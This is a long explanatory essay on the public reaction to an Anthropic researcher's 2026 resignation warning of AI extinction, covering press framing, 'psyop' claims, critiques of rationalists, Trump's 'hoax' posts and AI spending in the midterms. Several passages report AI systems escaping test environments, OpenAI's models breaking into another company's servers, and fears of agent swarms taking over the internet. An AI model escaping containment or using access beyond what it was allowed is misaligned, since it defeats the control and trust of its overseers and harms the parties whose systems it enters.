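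Other researchers soon agreed with Coxon, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the industry needed to slow down. Paul Christiano, whose government appointment had upset some NIST staff in 2024, warned of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, the same week he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The AI researcher Gary Marcus disagreed, saying he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the mood a "doom loop".

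Members of both parties responded. Ted Cruz, who in 2024 had called AI safety a new pretext for censorship, now said the risk was "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was already planning his ban. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to oversee the most advanced models. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the post led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. But an Agence France-Presse report of September 14 still described Congress as deadlocked, so the response had so far been mostly statements.

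### Why this warning spread

Gizmodo's staff were "gobsmacked" by the reaction because Coxon had revealed nothing secret. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted at least four similar warnings since 2023, most from more senior people. Leike's resignation post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's in February 2026 drew about a million in its first two days.

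Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had already turned against the industry over data centers. These were not a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and polls first showed majority opposition to them in February and March 2026. By the time Coxon posted, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, had also moved to pause or restrict construction. People who already distrust a company are probably more willing to listen when an employee says it is endangering them, even though anger about a power bill gives them no special reason to believe AI could cause extinction.

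Coxon told Wired that his reach was "basically a question of timing" and mentioned the recent cases of AI systems escaping from test environments. Timing could explain why Sharma had a small audience, since he quit five months before OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers. It explains less well why the open letter of July 2026 reached far fewer people than Coxon did, because more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed it after the break-in. The wording may be part of the reason. The letter asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everybody.

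Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* said Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", and compared the reply to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. AI researchers had exchanged such numbers for years, often to say that they were very uncertain. Most people use percentages differently, and would not board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing even if the engineers were unsure of the figure.

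Luck also plays a part. Lichtenberg cites research on information cascades, in which people stop relying on their own judgment because so many others seem to have made up their minds. Suppose readers start out undecided about a warning, each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time, and they give their opinions one after another. The first two say they believe the warning. The third has a hunch that it is false, but two hunches against one still favor the warning by 3 to 2, so the third reader also says they believe it. Everyone afterward is in the same position, so a million endorsements can contain no more information than the first two. Whether the cascade starts at all depends on who happens to speak first.

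As Lichtenberg points out, the view count is poor evidence that Coxon was right, though a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Hubinger and Marks know the technology, so they were not simply copying strangers. But they work for the same company and talk to the same people, so their agreement should count for less than that of two independent witnesses.

None of these explanations depends much on the messenger's standing. Hinton had a far better scientific reputation than Coxon but less effect. Coxon's obscurity may even have helped, because on the first day his critics had no fan fiction or group house to bring up.

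### Reporting the warning and investigating the man

On September 9, outlets on opposite sides of politics told almost the same story. *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, by Harding in the conservative Daily Wire, was brief and neutral, and ran when the post had 86 million views. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, by Williamson (2026) on the British socialist site Novara Media, was longer. Both outlets put the same sentence from Coxon beneath the headline: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Novara's headline is slightly wrong, because Coxon said "by the end of the decade", while Hubinger spoke of the next ten years.

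Megyn Kelly, a conservative host, gave Coxon his first long interview on September 10. The accompanying article on her site, *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path*, explains superintelligence, describes the break-in by OpenAI's models and mentions the old complaint that AI companies exaggerate how powerful their products are to raise the companies' value. Kelly also asked Coxon about his alleged political motives and any connection with Sanders's bill. Of all the coverage discussed here, hers came closest to giving a full account of Coxon's warning while questioning him fairly.

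Other conservative sites focused more on the motives. Also on September 10, Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), with a headline saying the story had become "a Lot More Complicated" and keywords including "AI fearmongering" and "Bernie Sanders". *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026), on the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection, pointed out in its headline that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. Two days later, *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026), on RedState, which belongs to the same company as Townhall, treated AI safety fears as part of a fight over regulation.

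The rudest label came from Gizmodo, a technology site with no conservative leanings. Its *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had worked only briefly at Anthropic, had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, and had a Wikipedia article by the next day. It also reported, in his favor, that he had left before his shares vested and so would not profit if his statements raised Anthropic's price. Coxon told Time that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the heads of the companies say the same things in public.

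Axios and Fortune spent little time on Coxon's biography. Axios explained what researchers fear and how long they have feared it, while Fortune examined why the public had suddenly noticed. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

Left-wing magazines disagreed about AI risk. On September 14 the Intercept published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), which directed readers' attention to data centers and military AI. The same day the Nation, one of the magazines Transformer had criticized for dismissing chatbots, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which advised, "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

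The coverage therefore divided only partly along party lines. The suspicion that Coxon was helping Sanders or the Democrats came from conservative sites, but the suspicion that AI companies use fear as advertising was common on both sides. The coverage hardly mentioned the rationalists. Fortune referred once to effective altruist forums, as one of the places where the idea of extinction had circulated, and Axios, Gizmodo and Kelly's site did not mention the community.

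### Was the alarm a "psyop"?

Elon Musk called the affair a psy-op (psychological operation), a military term for manipulating what people believe. On the *All-In* podcast, David Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" connected with election season and with the threat that open-source AI poses to the big companies. Someone would have to have run such an operation, and none of the obvious suspects fits well.

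Anthropic had a listing to promote, but these accusations would have been a risky way to excite investors. Coxon had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger had said that it did not know how to control what it was building, and Sacks himself demanded that the listing be paused until someone could investigate Coxon's claims. Democrats might gain from the alarm in November, but Cruz, a Republican, was among the first senators to take it seriously. Strict rules might well hurt companies that release open models, which gives Anthropic a possible motive but doesn't show that it acted on one. Musk is also an awkward person to cite for the hoax claim, because he has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20% and within the week was supporting calls for AI companies to slow down.

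There is better evidence that Coxon had ordinary help from publicists. On September 24 Pirate Wires, the newsletter that had reported on Dan Hendrycks's company during the SB 1047 fight, said that the PR firm DEY., which represents many prominent AI-risk advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any third party. One source told Pirate Wires that DEY. had also booked Nate Soares of MIRI for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement, which would mean the firm knew about it in advance. A user of the Free Republic forum copied Pirate Wires' summary there under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026). RedState's headline was *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). "Receipts" usually means documents, but Pirate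 Wires' summary cites unnamed sources.

If the report is right, it could damage Coxon's credibility on one point. If he said nobody was helping him while a firm was arranging his interviews, he misled the public, and journalists have good reason to say so. Much depends on the dates, because someone whose post draws 100 million views may need help with press calls by the next morning, and a denial that was true when he made it could be false two days later. The claim about Soares is more troubling because it implies planning before the resignation. The exclusive for the Wall Street Journal also implies some planning, though people who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper first.

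But Coxon could have planned his resignation for maximum effect and still meant every word of it. People hire publicists whether or not they believe what they are saying, so the presence of one tells us very little about belief. Coxon's equity is better evidence that he was sincere. He told Axios that he gave it up two months before it would have vested, and it was probably worth a good deal because Anthropic was about to go public. A cynic could answer that he gained fame in return, and Gizmodo observed that he would now have more career choices. But this does not explain why Hubinger and Marks agreed with him while still employed at Anthropic, or why employees had signed the July letter before anybody had heard of him.

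The Future of Life Institute pays for publicity more openly. Its Digital Media Accelerator funds people who make videos and other online content about the risks of AI. This would mislead viewers if the creators did not disclose the money, or if the institute persuaded people who were not worried about AI to act as if they were. Pirate Wires' summary does not connect Coxon with the institute. Even if every video about extinction were an advertisement, that would not settle whether AI is dangerous, because people also advertise true claims.

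The people who complained about a campaign seem to have had one themselves. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, gathered more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around the resignation and sorted them into nine lines of attack on AI-risk advocates. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third targeted METR, which tests AI models. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) found that each line predated Coxon's post and spiked right after it. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, industry political groups, the *All-In* podcast or the White House. The list also includes Alliance for the Future, the group Brian Chau had led against SB 1047.

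Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups promote concern about AI risk, but concludes that the accusation of running an influence campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets. The data don't fully support this conclusion. Johnston used keyword searches to find accounts attacking AI safety, so the sample can't be used to measure the size of the backlash relative to other posts. A sudden spike could also occur if many people independently disliked a widely read post. Some of the loudest critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left. Most of the attackers probably meant what they said, as Coxon probably did.

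The timing of the spike matters more to the politics of reputation than who coordinated it. Hardly any early news coverage connected Coxon with effective altruism, but people hostile to regulation did so almost at once. The association reached the public mainly through opponents who already wanted to defeat the message.

### Ian Duncan's reference check

Ian Duncan, a software engineer, started writing the essay "Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse" because of Coxon. Duncan's father-in-law, a doctor, had texted that a frightened coworker had suffered a panic attack and was no longer sure about having children. The essay came out on September 16 and is probably the fullest attempt by a blogger to get from the community's history to distrust of its warning. The Chinese business site Huxiu ran an abridged translation two days later, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (Huxiu, 2026), whose title describes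 a rationalist subculture coming to light behind a researcher's resignation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The loudest voices warning of extinction come from one subculture, about 25 years old, whose members think they reason better than other people.
2. That subculture works like a religion, and its history includes coercive workshops, a violent splinter group, race science and a fondness for autocracy.
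3. Its members now work at the AI companies, at the organizations that evaluate them and at the foundations that fund safety work, and many are friends or lovers.
4. People so entangled cannot check one another properly.
5. Even if Coxon is sincere, the public should therefore rely on declared interests, independent replication and outside oversight instead of on a few prophets.

It is unclear whether Coxon fits the opening claim. He told Wired that he admires *AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander co-wrote, so he reads at least some of the community's work. But JD Vance has also read the scenario, and admiring it does not make Coxon a member of the community. Hubinger fits much better, because he worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic. Hinton, who told the BBC that week that a 10% risk of extinction was a "not unreasonable" estimate, does not fit at all.

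The comparison with religion is largely accurate. Duncan describes the Secular Solstice, a rationalist winter ceremony with a 28-person choir that drew nearly 500 people to a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. The lights went down one by one, and the organizer, Raymond Arnold, told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, has called himself a "village priest". The resemblance to religion doesn't show that he is wrong about AI. The ceremony also counts against the idea that the warnings are marketing, because people selling a product have little reason to mourn the end of the world among themselves.

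Duncan's better point is about overconfidence. The hero of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story believes in "heroic responsibility", the idea that if something terrible happens, it is your fault for not preventing it. A group devoted to overcoming bias can also start treating membership as proof that a person has overcome it. Both habits could lead people to overrate their own importance and trust one another's estimates too much. This gives outsiders some reason to discount the community's estimates, but not to dismiss them entirely.

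Duncan's material on autocracy is harder to use against Coxon. Duncan traces how the neoreactionary Curtis Yarvin moved from the edges of the rationalist community to Peter Thiel's patronage, and then to an influence on Vance that Vance acknowledges. But Thiel has lately counted Yudkowsky and other AI safety advocates among the forces of the Antichrist, and Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The people Duncan finds most alarming ended up on the side that wants fewer limits on AI. Their rise is a reason to worry about the government, but it doesn't clearly bear on whether to believe a warning that the government rejects.

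Critics complained that the essay was one long ad hominem. Duncan replied in October in *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026), agreeing that the claim that AI is very likely to kill everyone must be judged on its merits. But Duncan argues that whether these people deserve to be trusted with keeping AI safe is a separate question, and that looking into the past of someone who applies for a position of trust is "a reference check". The Center for Applied Rationality, for example, admitted that it had lent legitimacy to a man facing credible allegations of abuse and had not responded adequately.

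This distinction is right, and it makes much of the original essay defensible, although after reading about sex, sects and fan fiction for 49 minutes, a reader may well have applied the reference check to the danger itself. Duncan compares extinction by AI to a planet-killing asteroid, which is worth somebody's attention but too improbable to build policy around, and calls estimates such as Hubinger's "vibes with a percent sign". The complaint about the estimates is fair. But scientists know from craters and surveys of the sky that an asteroid like the one that ended the dinosaurs hits about once in 100 million years, or one chance in ten million per decade. If nobody has comparable evidence for AI, nobody can say that its risk is as small. Duncan also admits that the community was right that AI would become powerful when most people thought the idea ridiculous. That is a reason to take the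 rest of its forecast seriously, but it does not show that the rest is correct.

Conflicts of interest are the strongest part of the case. Duncan estimates that a Bay Area engineer works with about 600 people in a decade. Assuming each of them knows 600 more, Duncan gets a total of 360,000, about the region's whole engineering workforce, but grants that the circles overlap. The estimate applies equally to engineers who have never heard of LessWrong, so it is an argument for finding evaluators outside the Bay Area.

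*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives more specific evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, says that AI companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". But the head of one member organization, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI and then ran the AI program of a philanthropy in the effective altruist network. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluation group. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in the forum's written rules on independence. For instance, the employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

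Bak-Coleman considers extinction a "crank" idea, but most of the conflicts on this list would encourage evaluators to play down AI's dangers. In the critic's hypothetical example, an evaluator who hopes for a job at an AI company, and wants to be invited back, gives its model a favorable review. Donors committed to reducing existential risk might create the opposite incentive, so evaluators should disclose both kinds of tie. Still, close ties between companies and their inspectors are a reason to fear that AI is more dangerous than the inspectors report. AI-risk advocates could adopt Duncan's proposals without giving up any of their warnings.

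### Trump's posts of September 14

On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents like those that had escaped from OpenAI might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Musk supported the call. On Monday morning, stocks slipped and Trump began posting.

"I am the Hoax Buster, and I'm right now breaking another Hoax," Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network. He was referring to the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would march into American cities. According to an Agence France-Presse report, RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he published six posts that day and called this hoax "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam". The Russia comparison refers to the investigation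 of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), quotes him as saying the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, said it made only China happy, and called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers".

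Trump blamed Democrats for stoking the panic, Basu reported for Axios. He also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". That afternoon he called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

The posts contradict one another in places. Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which makes little sense if the danger is imaginary. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks, however, had spent a year telling Republicans that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would crush smaller competitors and make Anthropic richer. Trump and Sacks cannot both be right about what regulation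 would do to the company. If Trump is right, an executive who asks for it most likely fears something worse than bankruptcy.

Trump did not draw on the rationalists' reputation in any of the quoted passages. He named no effective altruists and did not mention cults, Berkeley or Harry Potter. He attacked Democrats, Amodei and unnamed people he cast as traitors, and he had previously used the word "hoax" for his impeachments, the Epstein files and complaints about the cost of living. He also called climate scientists' warnings a scam, even though those scientists work at ordinary universities and government agencies and have a conventional public image. So he probably would have treated AI risk the same way if the first people to warn about it had been conventional engineering professors.

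His staff and allies did mention effective altruism. At around the same time, the White House shared a message from a Pentagon account saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". The idea that someone had manufactured the panic also drew heavily on Sacks's talk of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruists. The community's reputation may therefore have helped persuade the people around Trump, but he did not mention the community to voters, most of whom would not have known whom he meant.

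### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's position softened within three weeks. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, reported that on October 4 he announced an AI task force of that name and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton's appointment suggests that Trump took AI risk more seriously than his "hoax" posts implied, though it also suits a president who thinks of AI mainly as a race with China.

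In September, Trump claimed to be the only guardrail necessary. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

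Trump's tone changed more than his policy. Throughout these months he put the race with China first and opposed binding rules of any strength. But he stopped treating the danger as wholly imaginary, which made it easier for other Republicans to acknowledge it. A senator who repeated Cruz's "scary as hell" on September 15 would have contradicted the president. By November, a senator could quote him in saying that AI had risks and needed some guardrails.

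Trump has not explained why he softened, but public anger about data centers and the approaching midterm elections are more plausible reasons than an improvement in the rationalists' reputation. Nothing had happened in the meantime to improve it. Duncan's essay was circulating in two languages, and conservative sites had spent late September writing about Coxon's publicist.

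## AI money and labels in the 2026 midterms

The midterms of November 3, 2026 were the first congressional elections in which AI companies, their investors and their employees spent heavily, some to promote regulation and others to prevent it. Until then, people who used the word "doomer" had mostly used it with officials, investors and one another. The election gave some evidence of whether ordinary voters cared about the label. If candidates lost votes because AI-risk advocates supported them, other politicians would have good reason to avoid those advocates.

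### The two networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that federal filings show $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides the states' AI laws. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 against candidates who wanted to regulate the industry and in support of those friendly to it.

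Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, and wants binding safety rules for the most powerful models. Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit at the center of Public First, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. Public First's super PACs instead took money from people at Anthropic, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. So it is slightly wrong to call Public First Anthropic's super PAC, though Anthropic's gifts probably let the nonprofit spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

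Each network built a separate arm for each party. Leading the Future had Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and Public First had Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Few voters who saw an ad from Jobs and Democracy would have guessed that it was connected to AI.

Gage reports that by November 6, pro-regulation super PACs, including some newer populist groups, had spent $44.4 million, while pro-industry ones had spent $27.9 million. (Another tracker put the total at $79 million, presumably because it counted more groups.) Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman had withdrawn a second $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected. David Sacks had long complained that rich donors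 were paying for fear of AI. That complaint fits this campaign better than it fits public opinion, though his own side had announced its $100 million first.

### Alex Bores in Manhattan

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act. This state law requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a Manhattan seat so Democratic that the primary effectively decides the election. Bores (2026) recalled in The Nation learning that Leading the Future had named him its main enemy. Three weeks later it promised to spend at least $10 million against him.

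An early ad attacked the RAISE Act itself, warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. The network apparently did not find this policy argument promising enough to keep using it with Manhattan Democrats. In January 2026 its Democratic arm spent $326,000 on an ad about Bores's old job at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The ad claimed he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE".

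Bores worked at Palantir for more than four years, and City & State (2026) reported that by the time he left in 2019 he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. He says that he never worked on the ICE contract and that he left because of it. The controversy had begun well before he left, so voters could fairly ask why he stayed. But his employment there was not enough evidence for the ad's claim that he built technology for ICE. The attack was awkward for Leading the Future because one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, cofounded Palantir and supports Trump. Josh Vlasto, the network's spokesman, replied that Lonsdale had given to its Republican arm.

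Vlasto himself used the "doomer" label. In a statement quoted in City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), he said Bores wanted to hand oversight of AI to bureaucrats in Albany to please "his ideologically motivated doomer supporters". He later told a reporter that Bores belonged to Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruists. These remarks were probably meant for political journalists and donors as much as for voters. But the Bores campaign says some of this vocabulary also went out on glossy mailers to people "who have never heard the word 'doomer'". That account appears in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a fundraising appeal on an effective altruist forum. It was meant to be funny, so it is poor evidence of how many such mailers there were. The appeal also accuses Leading the Future of helping with a Twitter account named "Jonathan Doomer" that posed as a violent AI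 safety activist, but a fundraising appeal is not enough to establish this.

Bores did have ties to effective altruism. Members of the movement urged one another to give him the legal maximum of $3,500, and a commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* praised the "great EA-minded staff around him". The person who posted that appeal told newcomers that it did not speak for the whole community. But when Bores addressed the public, he said "AI Goliaths" wanted to take over "our safety, our workforce, and our kids' minds" for profit, a message voters could agree with without having thought about extinction.

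Leading the Future eventually spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Estimates of the money spent for him vary more. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies that Public First spent about $13 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put all the pro-safety spending at $19 million, which would include allies such as the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, who had his own super PAC. Even on the lowest figure, outside groups spent more for Bores than against him.

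Bores lost on June 23 to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. The loss is weak evidence that support from AI-safety donors, who had spent heavily on Bores, was a liability. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, so voters did not choose a candidate who disagreed with Bores about AI. Lasher also had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, for whom he used to work (Fortune, 2026). Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to support Lasher, and observers had expected him to win.

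Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also reported that Vlasto did not celebrate the result. Calvin may be right about the backlash, but at least $13 million in favorable advertising would have raised an obscure assemblyman's profile anyway. It is impossible to tell from this race how much the word "doomer" hurt Bores, because any voters who heard it also heard about Palantir, ICE and innovation, along with a great deal of praise.

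Lasher's victory speech better shows what a Manhattan politician considered embarrassing. He told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". He did not joke about rationalists or effective altruists. He treated Anthropic's side as another rich AI company trying to buy a seat, and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of the industry.

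On the same day, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had helped stop, won his race for the state Senate. He had campaigned openly against AI super PACs. Republican voters evidently did not reject him for defying the administration on AI safety, though one state race does not prove much.

### The November results

In the general election, Democrats took at least seven Republican Senate seats, including those in Kansas and South Carolina, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). Gains this large make it hard to tell how AI money, or association with AI-risk advocates, affected the results. The table shows the main races outside Leading the Future's safe seats in which the two networks backed a candidate, as Gage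 reported.

| Race | Candidate | Backed by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | Won |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | Lost |
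| Texas 35th | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First | Lost |
| Texas 9th | Alex Mealer (R) | Public First | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First | Won |
| Ohio 7th | Brian Poindexter (D) | Public First | Won |
| Pennsylvania 7th | Bob Brooks (D) | Public First | Won |
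| California 11th | Scott Wiener (D) | Public First | Won |

Of the thirteen candidates in the table, every Democrat won and every Republican lost except Ricketts, whose opponent was an independent. Only eight of the thirteen results fit a pattern in which Public First's candidates won and Leading the Future's lost. The results therefore give no reason to think that voters cared which AI faction had paid for the ads, and no sign that support from AI-risk advocates hurt any candidate.

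Leading the Future's most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million for Graham (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may not explain the upset in such a conservative state, since Democrats also won in Kansas, where AI groups had spent just $81,000.

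Leading the Future won many safe seats, which could make its record look better than it was. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry inflates its success rate by giving small sums to candidates almost certain to win. AI donors had also become cautious about close races. Sledge found that, before the election's final week, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

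Scott Wiener's win is the most relevant because few elected politicians have had such a long public connection with AI-risk advocates. He wrote SB 1047, the California bill whose opponents had warned of effective altruist influence. In October Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. The Democratic wave doesn't explain his win, since San Francisco would have elected a Democrat to Congress in any year. But he had represented the city in the state Senate for years, so voters had many other reasons to like or dislike him. His race shows at most that a candidate with this connection can win among San Francisco Democrats.

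Two newer groups had the best record. Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, opposed six candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which takes money from AI workers and teachers' unions, opposed five. Gage reports that all eleven targets lost, but both groups opposed Ohio senator Jon Husted, so there were ten people, nine of them Republicans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists twelve competitive races, and the Republican lost eleven of them. If a group had opposed nine Republicans chosen at random from races like those, the chance of all nine losing would have been a little under half. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

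Local votes on data centers are clearer evidence because ballot measures carry no party label. Voters opposed data centers on 40 of 41 measures in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Harwood, North Dakota, was the industry's only win. Such measures reach the ballot mainly where residents are already angry, so the results overstate national opposition. Even so, the industry lost in conservative towns as well as liberal ones. Voters could oppose data centers without deciding whether AI might cause extinction.

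An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that larger shares said the same of government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. In June, Rogelberg reported that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in another survey, though its importance had risen faster than any other issue's. People readily say that an issue mattered when a pollster names it, so the ranking is probably a better guide to how many votes AI changed, at least as of June.

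### What the winning campaigns talked about

Democrats campaigned against the technology industry far more than Republicans did. For *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation, searched for political ads on television, radio and social media. It found 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones that used what it calls tech accountability messages. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Mary Peltola, running for the Senate in Alaska, blamed data centers for higher bills, and an ad in North Carolina attacked Buckhout for her support from AI super PACs.

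The study does not measure how often candidates mentioned extinction. Its search terms included "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," but not "AI," "superintelligence" or "extinction," so the search could have missed an ad that warned only that AI might kill everyone. The group noticed a few candidates "warning of AI's dangers", without saying which dangers. Mentions of extinction were probably rare, since the group's staff reviewed ads from 136 races and reported so many about bills and billionaires, but nobody has published a count.

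Other reports from the campaign support this. Il Foglio's *Hated big tech* (2026) described Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, standing next to a cow and promising to protect farms from "the bulldozers of big data". Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who beat Husted in Ohio, called him "the face of Ohio's data centres" and talked about electricity prices. In Semafor's *The year tech started losing*, one writer thought voters wanted candidates who would protect their jobs, homes and time.

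Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race, is an important exception. In October, three weeks before the election in this swing state, he called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and asked for a ban on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself. This is very close to what Eliezer Yudkowsky wants. A pro-AI conservative group spent about $1 million supporting his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers. El-Sayed might have won by more or less if he had kept quiet, but he and his advisers evidently did not expect the demand to lose him the election.

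In both Kansas and Manhattan, the industry's attacks used villains whom local voters already disliked. A pro-AI group in Kansas warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit", and the most prominent attack in Manhattan used ICE. Political consultants usually test messages before paying to broadcast them, so if "doomer" had tested well, it would presumably have been widespread in the ads. Jasmine Sun, the technology writer who had warned of violence over AI, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization rooted in effective altruism, that the word had been "an extremely effective insult" in Washington. It can be effective there because people know which group it refers to, and still be useless on television in Kansas.

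AI-risk advocates also avoided mentioning extinction when they celebrated. Michael Kleinman runs American policy for the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks. Kleinman (2026), in *The pro-human movement is winning*, accused AI companies of peddling "companions for children, replacement for workers" and of forcing data centers on communities. He did not mention superintelligence, and he claimed the victory for a movement broad enough to include people with no opinion on it.

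### Did the "doomers" win?

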